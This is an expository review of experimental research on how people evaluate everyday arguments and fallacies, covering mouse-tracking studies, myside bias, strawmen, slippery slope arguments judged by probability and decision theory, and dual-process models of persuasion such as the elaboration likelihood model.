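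The evidence on whether people skip the questions is mixed. Shaw found in 1996 that people who had to criticise arguments mostly disputed the truth of the reasons and seldom asked how well those reasons supported the claim. But in 2017 Schellens and colleagues interviewed people without special training, who overwhelmingly raised the right questions for each type of argument, such as whether an authority was an expert in the right area. Perhaps people know the questions but don't always think to ask them.

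### Three fallacies and where the checking fails

In *Think Twice*, Schulze tries to identify the step at which people fail to correct each fallacy. Schulze treats a fallacy as an instance of Kahneman's substitution, in which a person answers an easy question in place of a hard one. The easy answer then goes uncorrected because the person doesn't check it, lacks the knowledge to check it, checks it with a faulty rule, or sees that it is wrong and gives it anyway.

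People sometimes give an answer they know to be wrong. In one experiment, they could win by drawing a red jelly bean from either a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a large one with 8 in 100. The small bowl gave the better chance, 10% against 8%, yet 82% of people chose the large bowl at least once in five draws. Schulze attributes this to the larger number of red beans, which people can't quite resist.

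| Fallacy | Easy question | Hard question | Why the easy answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If it rains, the streets are wet. The streets are wet, so it's raining." | Do rain and wet streets go together? | Does the conclusion follow? | The person doesn't check, or doesn't know what "follow" means in logic |
| "Please extend my thesis deadline. My dog just died." | Do I feel sorry for the student? | Does the student meet the criteria for an extension? | The person knows that pity is not one of the criteria but can't bring themselves to refuse |
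| "My computer crashed after the Windows update, so the update did it." | Did the update come first? | Did the update cause the crash? | The person is too stressed to check, doesn't know how to show a cause, or is prejudiced against Microsoft |

The scheme is tidy but hard to test. Schulze allows that the Windows argument could succeed for three different reasons, so the type of fallacy doesn't determine which thinking error the person made. The examples are also invented, and nobody answered the easy questions separately, as Kahneman's participants did for Tom W. Still, the case of the student's dog raises the possibility that people who accept a bad argument sense that it is bad, which the simplest version of the corrective model ignores.

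### Following the cursor

Researchers can look for this kind of awareness by recording how people move a computer mouse. An argument appears at the bottom of the screen, with a button marked "Strong" in one top corner and one marked "Weak" in the other. The person moves the cursor from the bottom to one of the buttons while software logs its position dozens of times a second. People who have no doubts tend to move fairly straight, while those who hesitate tend to drift towards the other button before turning back. Researchers measure the drift by the area between the cursor's path and a straight line, or by how far and how long the cursor strays onto the other button's side of the screen.

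The corrective model implies that people who correctly reject a fallacy should first drift towards "Strong", their intuitive answer, and then turn back, while people who accept it should go straight to "Strong". If people have logical intuitions about arguments, those who reject the fallacy can go straight to the correct answer, and those who accept it should drift towards the correct answer on the way to "Strong".

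Mouse-tracking studies of puzzles had mostly favoured the corrective model. Travers, Rolison and Feeney used the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2016 and found that people who solved a puzzle tended to start towards the tempting answer, while those who gave the tempting answer showed no attraction to the right one. This pattern did not appear in moral dilemmas about killing one person to save many. People switched sides in only about 20% of those trials, and did so equally often whichever answer they finally gave.

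In 2022 researchers in Finland applied the method to everyday arguments. They wrote 63 fallacies and 57 reasonable arguments and had three scholars rate each one independently. They dropped any argument that a scholar found hard to assess or that the three disagreed about. This removed about a sixth of the fallacies and half of the reasonable arguments, leaving 53 and 29. One of the dropped arguments was that a book should be in the library because the catalogue shows that nobody has borrowed it. If experts can't agree on whether that is a good argument, it is hard to say that anyone else has judged it wrongly.

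The 58 participants, many of them students, judged 60 arguments without special instructions. They then judged another 60 arguments, with 30 participants instructed to go by their first impressions and the other 28 to think as carefully as they could. Each group had read that its own method usually gave the best results.

The instructions changed how fast people answered but did not reliably change how well they answered. People told to trust their first impressions sped up and called more arguments strong, both good and bad, though the increase in "strong" ratings could have been due to chance. People told to think carefully slowed down but did no better. Neither instruction changed how much the cursor moved onto the wrong side of the screen.

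The difference between errors and correct answers was clearer. People took longer to give wrong answers than right ones and moved the cursor less directly, on average leaning towards the right answer first. This contradicts the corrective model's prediction that errors come quickly and without hesitation. The researchers concluded that people who accept a fallacy may be dimly aware that something is wrong with it.

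The experiment was small, though, and its participants made very few errors. That left neither set of instructions much room to improve or harm their judgement, and the paths of their errors come from a handful of trials. Difficult arguments could also produce the same pattern without any hidden sense of the right answer, because people would hesitate over them and get them wrong more often. Some of the fallacies can't have tempted anybody. In one, the premises are that Heikki is taller than Ilkka and Ilkka is taller than Jussi, and the conclusion is that Heikki is shorter than Jussi.

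### Does telling people to think make them think?

The Finnish result might mean that careful thought doesn't help people judge arguments, or just that an instruction to think carefully doesn't produce much extra thought. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) provides the best evidence on how such instructions work. Isler and Yilmaz randomly assigned 3,667 people in Britain to 18 conditions and gave them five puzzles: the three from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a version of the roses syllogism and a probability problem. The table gives average scores for 14 of the conditions, calculated from the reported score distributions, next to the average for the two control groups.

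| What people had to do | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing special (control groups) | 2.2 |
| Rely on emotion rather than reason | 1.4 |
| Answer within 5 seconds | 1.5 |
| Answer within 10 seconds | 1.6 |
| Memorise a pattern of dots (two levels of difficulty) | 1.9 and 1.9 |
| Describe a time when intuition worked | 2.2 |
| Describe a time when careful reasoning worked | 2.3 |
| Rely on reason rather than emotion | 2.3 |
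| Wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering | 2.2 and 2.3 |
| Earn 20 pence for each right answer | 2.5 |
| Justify each answer in writing | 2.5 |
| Take a short training in common biases | 2.7 |
| Take a longer version of the training | 3.2 |

Making people think less is much easier than making them think more. Deadlines, a memory task and a prompt to follow their emotions all lowered scores. Telling people to use reason had no effect, nor did forcing them to wait. Money and written justifications helped a little, and training helped most. But training also teaches people which mistakes to look for, so its success doesn't show that effort alone is enough.

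Under both deadlines, people made more of the tempting mistakes, but they also gave more wrong answers that nobody finds tempting, which looks like guessing or misreading. The prompt to rely on emotion increased only the tempting mistakes. People also often missed the deadlines, meeting the 10-second limit 63% of the time and the 5-second limit 30% of the time.

Asking people in the Finnish experiment to think carefully didn't make them more accurate, but this is weak evidence about deliberation, because a similar prompt doesn't help with puzzles either. The result for first impressions is a bit more informative. Asking people to follow their emotions made them clearly worse at puzzles, whereas asking the Finns to follow their first impressions didn't make them reliably worse at arguments. Still, it's hard to learn much about what deliberation adds from arguments that almost everyone gets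 right, and in another experiment researchers did lower people's acceptance of one type of fallacy, the slippery slope.

### Whether textbook fallacies tempt anyone

The Finns may have made few errors because textbook fallacies don't fool many people. Paglieri (2016) argues for this in *Don't worry, be gappy!* and would like to retire the word "fallacy". On the standard view, a fallacy is a mistake that is also attractive, common and hard to correct. Whether it is a mistake is a question of logic, but the other three are claims about people, and Paglieri finds little evidence for them.

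Paglieri, with Maarten Boudry and Massimo Pigliucci, had already put the difficulty as a dilemma, which they call the Fallacy Fork. If we define a fallacy narrowly, so that every instance is a bad argument, hardly anyone commits it. If we define it broadly enough to cover what people really say, many of the instances turn out to be good arguments. Consider these two:

> My wife hasn't said that she is giving me a birthday present, so she isn't giving me one.
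> The airline hasn't said that my flight is late, so it isn't late.

Missing evidence can support a conclusion if the evidence would probably have appeared otherwise. If no delay has been announced, a flight is probably on time, because airlines announce delays. But hearing nothing about a present is a poor reason to think there isn't one, because people keep presents secret. An argument can also be reasonable even though its form is logically invalid. Someone who always has a fever with the flu and has one today may sensibly suspect the flu, if other causes of fever are unlikely. But few people would use the same form of argument to conclude that King Kong is a chimpanzee because he and chimpanzees are both primates.

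Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have tested whether people can tell good versions of textbook fallacies from bad ones. In one study, people read short dialogues in which Adam tries to convince Barbara that a drug does or doesn't have side effects, citing one experiment or fifty. Barbara already has a weak or strong opinion. Participants judged how far Barbara would accept the argument.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives a standard for their answers. Suppose that a drug is as likely to be toxic as safe, that a test detects a toxic drug half the time, and that it never gives a false alarm. After n tests with no sign of harm,

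probability that the drug is safe = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ)

This gives 67% after one test and 97% after five. So "nobody has found any side effects" is a weak argument after one test but a strong one after several. According to Paglieri, participants' judgements took account of the amount of evidence, its direction and Barbara's prior belief, and matched the Bayesian predictions almost perfectly.

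This is good evidence that people have a feeling for argument strength, and it makes them less likely to be routinely jumping from "an expert says so" to "it's true". But it doesn't show how often fallacies succeed. People who rate fifty experiments above one may still be too impressed by one, especially when nobody has pointed out the number. The participants were also predicting somebody else's reaction to a drug they had no stake in.

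Paglieri still thinks bad arguments can mislead people. An argument that leaves something unsaid relies on the listener to fill the gap, and a clever speaker can get them to fill it wrongly. Paglieri would teach students to watch for this instead of warning them against errors they wouldn't make anyway. This fits what Evans and Stanovich say about hostile environments, in which other people choose the cues.

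### Arguments for one's own side

People make many more mistakes when they care about the conclusion. Myside bias is the tendency to judge arguments or evidence more favourably when they support one's own view. In a 2024 follow-up to the Finnish experiment, researchers tested for this bias online with 249 people in the United Kingdom. They judged 48 arguments on whether to bring back the death penalty, whether to compensate victims of phishing (online fraud that tricks people into giving away passwords or bank details) and whether action on climate change can wait.

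For each topic, the researchers wrote equal numbers of arguments for and against, half strong and half weak. They used critical questions like Walton's to decide what made an argument strong or weak. A strong appeal to authority, for example, cites an impartial expert in the right field, and a strong appeal to consequences names likely consequences. The set also included arguments from analogy and arguments that treat one thing as a sign of another. Participants gave their own views only at the end, and the researchers used these to work out which arguments were on each person's side.

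People judged 81% of the arguments correctly when strength and side agreed, meaning the argument was strong and for their side or weak and for the other side. When strength and side conflicted, they got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. They recognised 58% of the weak arguments for their own side as weak but only 36% of the strong arguments for the other side as strong, so they were biased more against the other side's arguments than in favour of their own. The bias appeared for every topic and all four types of argument.

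The corrective model predicts that correct answers on conflict items will take longer than biased ones and that the cursor will drift more on its way to them. The median time was 4.9 seconds for correct answers and 4.8 for errors, and the cursor's path was only very slightly more curved for correct answers. Both differences are in the predicted direction but too small to matter much. Conflict itself didn't slow people down either.

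The 2024 results also differ from those of 2022, when errors were slower than correct answers and leaned towards the correct one. By 2024 the researchers had updated their prediction. A newer version of the logical intuition account implies that errors and correct answers on conflict items should look alike, because both result from competition between intuitions. The 2024 results fit this version better than they fit the corrective model. But the logical intuition account could have accommodated either year's pattern, so each gives it less support.

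One of the two main explanations for the similarity between fair and biased answers is that people relied on intuition for both. They have heard thousands of arguments and may have learned to sense a bad one, but they also feel drawn to their own side, and the stronger feeling would decide their answer. Half the answers came within about four seconds, which is little more than it takes to read an argument of this length and leaves little time to deliberate.

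Alternatively, people may have deliberated before giving both biased and fair answers. Some might think an argument through and admit that their opponents have a point, while others use the same few seconds to find a flaw in it. In an experiment on climate arguments by Bago, Rand and Pennycook, people who had a chance to deliberate moved closer to what they already believed. If that happened here too, biased answers would take as long as fair ones without being any more intuitive.

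The researchers mention a less flattering possibility, that people could have stopped reading once they knew which side an argument was on, because every argument stated its claim before its reason. Nearly a quarter of the answers took a second or less, which is hardly enough time to read anything, although leaving these out barely changed the results. But people who ignored the reasons would have called all their own side's arguments strong and all the other side's weak. The participants often didn't, so most of them must have read on.

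It is also unclear how much of this is really bias. Most participants thought that climate action can't wait and that Britain shouldn't bring back the death penalty. So the "strong arguments for the other side" were largely the same for nearly everyone, and some may have been less convincing than the researchers intended. People could also have rated them lower because the reasons clashed with their prior beliefs, without any wish to protect their side.

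### Quick judgements and slow ones

A direct way to separate the two readings is to hurry people and see whether they fall back on their own views. Hornikx and colleagues did this in 2021 with arguments about causes and effects. The ratings people gave under time pressure were unrelated both to those they gave with time to think and to whether they accepted the claims. If intuition had supplied the answer that suited them, the hurried ratings should have followed their opinions. Those ratings may have been mostly noise, which is a risk with any deadline, so the study doesn't clearly show that haste changes how people judge arguments.

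In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) used the strawman, the fallacy of distorting an opponent's view to make it easier to attack, to compare quick and slow tasks. Their 20 volunteers, all left-wing and interested in politics, read 30 short exchanges between two speakers. In 20 of the exchanges, the second speaker replied with a strawman. For example, the first speaker says that we should do more for refugees fleeing war, and the second answers that we can't let just anyone and everyone in without background checks.

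First, the volunteers saw each argument for about seven seconds and answered a question about what a speaker had said. Their accuracy and speed did not reliably depend on which side made the argument. They then rated all the arguments from 1 to 10, with no time limit and with instructions to ignore their own opinions. They rated left-wing arguments over three points higher than right-wing ones, and strawmen about 0.85 points lower than honest replies. Finally, an interviewer asked them to explain their ratings. Fewer than half of their explanations mentioned the distortion, and they were no better at spotting it when it came from the right.

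Seremeta and colleagues take this as a sign that political bias and the fallacy's effect both come from deliberation, since neither appeared in the quick task. That conclusion is bold, because the tasks differed in much more than speed. The quick one tested what people remembered, and the slow one tested what they thought of it. A person can dislike an opponent's statement at once and still remember it exactly, so the quick task could have missed an immediate bias.

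The "effect of the fallacy" is also the reverse of what the phrase suggests, because people who had time to think marked the strawmen down. They usually didn't say what was wrong with them, as one would expect if they had a sense of good argument that they couldn't put into words. But the penalty was small next to the advantage of being on the side people favoured. Left-wing strawmen averaged 6.0, while honest right-wing replies averaged 3.1.

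## Slippery slope arguments

Getting people to think for longer can lower their opinion of slippery slope arguments. But some of these arguments are good, so a lower opinion isn't always more accurate.

### A chain of likely steps

Someone who makes a slippery slope argument objects to a small step, A, because it will lead to something worse, B, and in the end to something bad, C. Take the student who wants more time for a thesis because their dog has died. The lecturer might refuse like this:

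> If I extend one deadline, other students will ask for extensions too.
> If they ask, I'll have to agree.
> If I agree, nobody will take my deadlines seriously.
> So I shouldn't extend this one.

If each of three steps has a 70% chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. So at least one step probably won't happen, even though each is likely. On the corrective model, people miss this because they only check whether they can picture each step.

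LibreTexts' *Slippery Slope Fallacy*, a page of an online logic textbook, uses the same calculation and counts a slippery slope argument as a fallacy only if the chance of reaching the last step is too low. Its example is a warning that cigarettes lead to cigars, then to marijuana, then to cocaine and heroin, until the smoker ends up unconscious under a bridge.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a slope look weaker than it is, because the result is the chance of reaching C by only one route. Students might also hear about the extension and start handing work in late without asking. So if the 70% figures are right, the chance that the extension ends badly is at least 34% and could be higher. A critic can also make almost any prediction look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

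### How bad the outcome is

A slippery slope argument is advice about what to do, so its strength depends on more than probability. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, therefore judge these arguments by decision theory, in which people compare actions by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. On this view, a slippery slope argument is stronger the more likely the bad outcome is and the worse it would be.

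They give pairs of examples that differ in only one of these respects. "Legalising cocaine will lead to more heroin use" seems stronger than the same claim about cannabis, because the outcome seems more likely. "Legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a much stronger objection than "legalising cannabis will lead to more people listening to reggae", even if both outcomes are equally likely, because hardly anyone objects to people listening to reggae. And the prospect of a communist state is a poor reason to oppose a ban on privately owned automatic weapons, because the ban is so unlikely to lead to one.

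The lecturer can do this calculation too. Say the extension is worth 10 points of benefit to the student, and the collapse of all deadlines would cost 20 points. If refusing leaves everything as it is, then

value of extending = 10 − 0.34 × 20 = 3.2

and the lecturer should extend the deadline. If the collapse would cost 50 points, the same sum gives 10 − 17 = −7, and the lecturer should refuse, even though the deadlines would probably survive. People take this kind of precaution all the time. Nobody needs to expect a fire to be right to buy a smoke alarm.

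The expected harm of the first step depends on how much that step adds to the risk. If there were a 20% chance that students would stop respecting the deadlines even without the extension, the extension would add only 14 percentage points. The expected harm would be 0.14 × 50 = 7, less than the benefit of 10, so the lecturer should extend the deadline after all. Speakers who warn of a slippery slope rarely mention how likely the bad outcome is without the first step.

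### Do people judge slopes this way?

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, gave 60 psychology students short texts that each ended in a slippery slope argument, and asked them to rate how convincing it was from 0 to 10. One argument opposed legalising voluntary euthanasia because this would lead to "medical murder" or, in other versions, make other patients feel their lives were less worthwhile. Some versions made the outcome seem likely, for example by reporting that doctors would find it hard to write clear guidelines, and others made it seem unlikely. The students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was likelier and when it was worse.

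Corner ran three more experiments of this kind for a doctoral thesis. In one, arguments with likely outcomes scored 5.8 on average and those with unlikely outcomes scored 4.4. The gap between arguments with very bad outcomes and those with milder ones was about as large. Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, also tested whether the arguments change minds. Students rated their support for voluntary identity cards before and after reading a strong or a weak slippery slope argument against them. Support fell by 1.25 points on an 11-point scale after the strong argument and by 0.25 after the weak one.

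People therefore respond to the right things, but it is less clear that they combine them correctly. Under decision theory, people should multiply probability by badness, so likelihood should matter more when the outcome is worse. Corner pooled the four experiments (313 people) and found no reliable sign of this. In the only experiment that showed a reliable interaction, with 97 sixth-form students, likelihood instead mattered more when the outcome was milder. Perhaps people roughly add probability and badness, in which case a frightening enough outcome would make an argument more convincing even when there was almost no chance of it happening.

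The texts also told participants more or less directly whether the outcome was likely. In everyday arguments people have to judge this for themselves, often over several steps, and these experiments don't show that they can.

### Why some slopes are slippery

One reason to take slippery slope arguments seriously is that once people accept a borderline case into a category, the next case looks less extreme. Corner and colleagues tested this with an invented dispute over which parts of Finland deserved protection for their natural beauty. Protection depended on how many large animal species lived in an area. Areas with 224 and 259 species had already qualified, and areas with 114 and 149 had not. The question was whether an area with 179 species should qualify.

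Students judged whether an area with 179 species should qualify for protection. Of the 15 who read that an area with 194 species had just qualified, 11 said that the area with 179 should too. None of the 15 who read that the newly protected area had 218 species said so. Other students read a slippery slope argument in which housing officials opposed protecting the new area because the one with 179 species would be next. They found this argument more convincing when the new area had 194 species (4.0 on average) than when it had 218 (2.6).

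People also change their own minds in this way. Corner asked 40 students twice whether the area with 179 species qualified, first after they had read that one with 218 did, and then after they had read that one with 194 did. Fewer than half said yes the first time and half did the second time, and nobody switched from yes to no.

The same thing happened without numbers. Students read about an imaginary island where voters were sorting crimes into those with sentences above and below 20 years. They then read the argument that if one kind of assault went into the lighter category, assault with a gun would follow. They rated the argument 5.0 when the first crime was assault with a knife, but only 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon. In a later version of this research, *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) found that people's confidence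 in their decisions about categories predicted how strong they thought the argument was.

This helps explain why some slippery slope arguments are much more convincing than others. Corner compares the warning that voluntary identity cards will become compulsory with an American campaign group's claim in 2001 that gay marriage would lead to people wanting to marry their pets. A voluntary card is a lot like a compulsory one, whereas marriage between two adults has very little in common with marriage to an animal. But similarity is only a rough guide to what will happen, because courts, elections and organised opposition can each stop one law from leading to another, very similar one.

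### When accepting a slope is a mistake

Someone who accepts a slippery slope argument may believe that A will lead to C, or may simply decide against A. Suppose there is a 34% chance that granting one extension will lead to the collapse of all deadlines. A lecturer who is convinced that the collapse will happen is mistaken, but refusing the extension because of the risk may not be a mistake. Accepting the argument is an error if the person overestimates how much A adds to the chance of C, or forgets to weigh the risk against what A is worth.

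The philosopher Enoch argued in 2001 that people should avoid even good slippery slope arguments, because people are bad at telling good ones from bad and will end up accepting bad ones, which is itself a slippery slope argument. Corner replies that participants consistently rated stronger slopes above weaker ones. That is a fair reply to the claim that people can't tell the difference at all, but people can rank two arguments correctly and still find both too convincing. In one experiment, arguments with unlikely outcomes still scored 4.4 out of 10.

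People's wishes can also bias their probability estimates. *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments* describes evidence that when Swedish doctors estimated how reforms such as legalising physician-assisted suicide would affect public trust in health care, their estimates reflected their own attitudes to the reforms. This is a problem for the Bayesian account, which takes people's probabilities as given and covers only whether their conclusions fit them. By that standard, someone who exaggerates the chance of C because they dislike A can still reason correctly. The paper's remedy is to demand evidence, or at least a good theoretical reason, that the slide is likely.

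It is therefore hard to prove that someone was wrong to find a slippery slope convincing. A researcher must either have a good estimate of the probability of C or find an inconsistency in people's answers.

### Who finds weak slopes logical

*And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies with people from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. The studies used 12 slippery slope arguments, half of them based on examples from logic textbooks and philosophy websites, and avoided disputed political subjects such as abortion. In one argument, a man who doesn't tidy his living room stops caring about the other rooms, and eventually his house collapses. Participants rated how logical each argument was from 1 to 9, where 5 meant neither logical nor illogical.

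The researchers had reasons to expect higher ratings of slippery slope arguments from conservatives, from liberals or from people at either extreme. More conservative people gave higher ratings in all four countries, with a modest average correlation of 0.24. Extremists did not differ reliably from moderates. In one American study, participants estimated how likely the chain of events was instead of how logical the argument was. More conservative participants still gave higher estimates, but the correlation was about half as strong as when other people rated the same six arguments for logic (0.16 against 0.31).

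Anderson and colleagues also looked at arguments people make unprompted. They had ChatGPT score about 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit for slippery slope thinking on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.47 in conservative forums and 0.40 in liberal ones. The difference is small, and the scores were rough, since ChatGPT exactly matched the researchers' own scores on only about two-thirds of the comments they checked. A high score also does not mean that the argument was bad.

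### Taking out the middle step

In Study 5, half of the 500 participants rated arguments with three parts. In one, Dan spends an extra $5 today, will spend an extra $20 tomorrow, and will soon be broke. The other half rated the same arguments without the middle step, so that Dan spends an extra $5 today and will soon be broke. People rated the arguments a little over half a standard deviation less logical without the middle step. Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals only when the middle step was included.

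These ratings are odd if they reflect probability. Suppose 1,000 people spend an extra $5, 10 of them go broke, and 6 of those 10 spend an extra $20 along the way. Then the short prediction comes true for 1% of them and the long one for 0.6%. The long prediction can never come true more often than the short one, because whenever it comes true, the short one does too. Psychologists call judging a combination of events to be likelier than one of the events in it the conjunction fallacy.

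But participants may not have committed this fallacy, because "logical" need not mean "likely". In the first study, the researchers told people to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion and to judge whether it followed from the argument. The later studies used much the same procedure. The long version explains how a small expense could lead to ruin, which the short version does not. Someone could reasonably say that the long version is more coherent and still think that Dan will be fine.

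It is also possible that people who read the short version didn't think of any route from $5 to ruin, and that the middle step in the longer version reminded others of one. Different people rated the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and being reminded of a route can be a good reason to raise an estimate. If that is what happened, the people who read the short version underestimated the risk.

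Anderson and colleagues suggest that slippery slope arguments appeal to people because each step seems to flow naturally into the next. This fits both the corrective model and Corner's finding about the Finnish areas, where an intermediate case brought two distant cases closer together. Participants in Study 5 rated only how logical the arguments were, so the results don't show whether they misjudged probability or sensibly preferred arguments without gaps.

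### Ten seconds to think

If intuition makes slippery slopes appealing, people who rely on it more should rate them higher. In Study 6, 404 people rated all 12 arguments and took a newer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one question, Emily's father has three daughters, the first two are called April and May, and participants must name the third. The tempting answer is June, but the correct answer is Emily. This question requires no arithmetic, so the test is less open to the complaint that it measures numerical ability. Participants also completed two questionnaires on how much they enjoy thinking and how much they trust their impressions.

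The researchers combined the three measures into an index of intuitive thinking. Conservatives scored higher on it, and it accounted statistically for just over a quarter of the link between ideology and ratings. But the researchers measured everything at the same time, so something else, such as education, might influence both the index and the ratings. Two of the three measures also depend on how people describe themselves.

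Study 7 is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. One group rated six slippery slopes in the usual way. The other read instructions to think carefully, ticked a box to confirm that they would, and could not answer until each argument had been on the screen for ten seconds. The average rating was 4.49 in the first group and 4.00 in the second. With 501 participants, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is fairly small, at 0.30 of a standard deviation.

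Deliberation seems to have a modest effect on how people judge weak slippery slope arguments. This is a little surprising, since similar prompts improved neither the Finns' judgements of mixed fallacies nor people's scores on Isler and Yilmaz's puzzles. Simpler prompts had failed in earlier research, so Anderson and colleagues combined several measures, which may be why their prompts worked. Participants could also have taken the instructions as a hint that something was wrong with the arguments.

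Another difficulty is that Study 7 used only weak arguments. Thinking harder may make people better at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, or just more critical of everything they read, and either would lower the ratings. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed to include some strong slippery slope arguments and check whether the ratings of those also fell.

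The effect looked larger among conservatives, whose average fell from 4.97 to 4.00, than among liberals, whose average fell by 0.21. Only the conservatives' change was reliable, but the difference between the two changes could well be chance (p = .105). Even the conservatives who answered in the usual way were neutral on average, so it would be an exaggeration to say they fell for the arguments.

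The studies also don't show that people who gave high ratings were wrong, because the researchers had no correct answers to compare the ratings with. In one of the arguments, a student fails a test, then fails the class and drops out of school. Nobody knows how often this happens, and for some students the worry is reasonable, though the argument about the collapsing house is less plausible.

These results also don't show that conservatives reason worse in general. The arguments were all slippery slopes that the researchers had picked as typical examples of a fallacy, so a higher rating always looked like worse reasoning. Someone who dismissed every slippery slope would have scored best, but would also ignore the warning about identity cards. Many of the arguments are about lapses in discipline, such as a broken diet, a late arrival or a baby whose parents give in, and conservatives may simply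 be more inclined to believe that leniency ends badly. Study 5 is some evidence against this, because conservatives did not give higher ratings when the same lapses led straight to disaster. Anderson and colleagues think that committed partisans may be especially likely to accept slippery slopes that suit their own politics. They didn't test this, but liberals and conservatives both made errors that favored their own side with political syllogisms.

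## An expert's endorsement against the quality of the arguments

In everyday argument, a listener who doesn't want to work through the reasons can judge the speaker instead. One example is Walton's shortcut from "an expert says A" to "A". Psychologists who study persuasion have tried to find out when people rely on the speaker rather than the reasons.

### Eight reasons for an examination

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted ideas for policy changes. The students sat in separate cubicles and listened to a recorded policy statement, supposedly to rate how well it would work on the radio. In every recording the same man proposed that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate.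 The researchers varied three things independently, which made eight groups of about 18 students:

- **Whether the exam would affect the listener.** The chancellor was planning changes either for the following year or for ten years later.
- **The source.** The proposal came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
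- **The arguments.** The strong version relied on data, for example that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both contained eight arguments and were equally long.

The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam afterwards. On this scale, 0 is the overall average and 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

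| | Expert, strong arguments | Expert, weak arguments | Non-expert, strong arguments | Non-expert, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam would affect them | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam would not affect them | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

On average, strong arguments raised the affected students' attitudes by 1.1, while an expert source raised them by only 0.1. Among the unaffected students, strong arguments raised attitudes by 0.3 and an expert source by 0.7.

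The evidence that the source mattered more to unaffected students was only just statistically significant. Another 18 students, who gave their opinion without hearing any recording, averaged −0.18. Only the affected students who heard strong arguments were reliably more favourable than that, so the expert's name alone didn't clearly persuade anyone.

The unaffected students recalled as many of the arguments as the affected students, so they had listened. But students who recalled more arguments didn't agree more, and Petty and colleagues concluded that persuasion depends on whether people evaluate the arguments. The affected students had the best reason to resist, because they would have to sit the exam, yet good arguments persuaded them most. They don't seem to have reasoned toward the conclusion they wanted, though this may not hold for views that are part of people's identity, as views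 on final exams rarely are.

The researchers chose the strong arguments because people in a pretest had mostly favourable thoughts about them, and the weak ones because people mostly thought of objections. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) presents the complaint that this makes the main result, that strong arguments work better on people who think about them, true by definition. The persuasion scholar O'Keefe therefore wants an independent standard of quality. Critical questions like Walton's could provide one, and the anecdote about the friend would do badly on them. The circularity doesn't explain why the same arguments made less difference to students whom the exam wouldn't affect.

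### Two theories of persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo built the elaboration likelihood model on results like these. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the merits of what someone says. People who do a lot of it take the central route to an opinion, while people who do little take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or good looks. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and a person's position on it depends on motivation (whether the issue affects them, whether they enjoy thinking) and ability (whether anything distracts them, how much they know). Petty and Cacioppo hold that opinions formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

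The same detail can persuade people in different ways, depending on how carefully they are thinking. A beautiful woman in an advertisement for a beauty product may be just a pleasant cue to someone who isn't thinking about the ad. Someone who is thinking carefully may take her looks as evidence that the product works, and someone in between may take them as a reason to pay attention. Petty and Briñol, in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, apply this to every feature of the source, the message, the audience and the setting.

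Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model began with experiments that varied the number of arguments and the likability of the speaker (Chaiken, 1980). Highly involved people changed their opinion more after six arguments than after two, whether or not the speaker was likable. Less involved people changed their opinion more when the speaker was likable, regardless of the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so they put eight arguments in every recording they used.

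In Chaiken's model, people who process a message heuristically apply simple rules from memory, such as "experts are right", while people who process it systematically examine all the information they think relevant. They can do both at once, so a cue such as an expert's endorsement may add to the effect of the arguments, be outweighed by them or bias how people interpret them. People may also want to defend a view or make a good impression instead of being accurate, and can use either kind of processing to do so.

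Unlike the corrective model, these theories are mainly about how much people think, and they don't require a quick answer that deliberation later overrules. Petty has suggested several reasons why experts count for less when people think hard. One is that the arguments outweigh a first impression, which resembles correction. Another is that people who are thinking about the arguments pay less attention to the source.

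The theories also allow for thought that is extensive but biased. Petty and Cacioppo hold that when an issue touches someone's central values, the person will either stop thinking or think in a way that protects their ego. Knowledge can also bias thought, because people who know many arguments for their own side find it easier to rebut the other. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* proposed that a personal stake makes people think fairly only if they know little about the topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. The Missouri students probably had few ready-made arguments about comprehensive exams, but people have many about politics.

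A source's expertise can also bias deliberation. In 1994 Chaiken and Maheswaran gave people a description of an answering machine that came from either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a brochure by the discount store K-Mart. When the description was mixed or ambiguous, the source influenced even careful readers' judgment of the arguments.

### When weak arguments do well

Under both theories, weak arguments should persuade nearly as well as strong ones when the audience doesn't care or can't pay attention, and superficial features such as length should then decide who wins. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a rule that "length implies strength", which people might learn because good cases are often longer and more detailed. They cite an experiment in which people who apparently followed such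 rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

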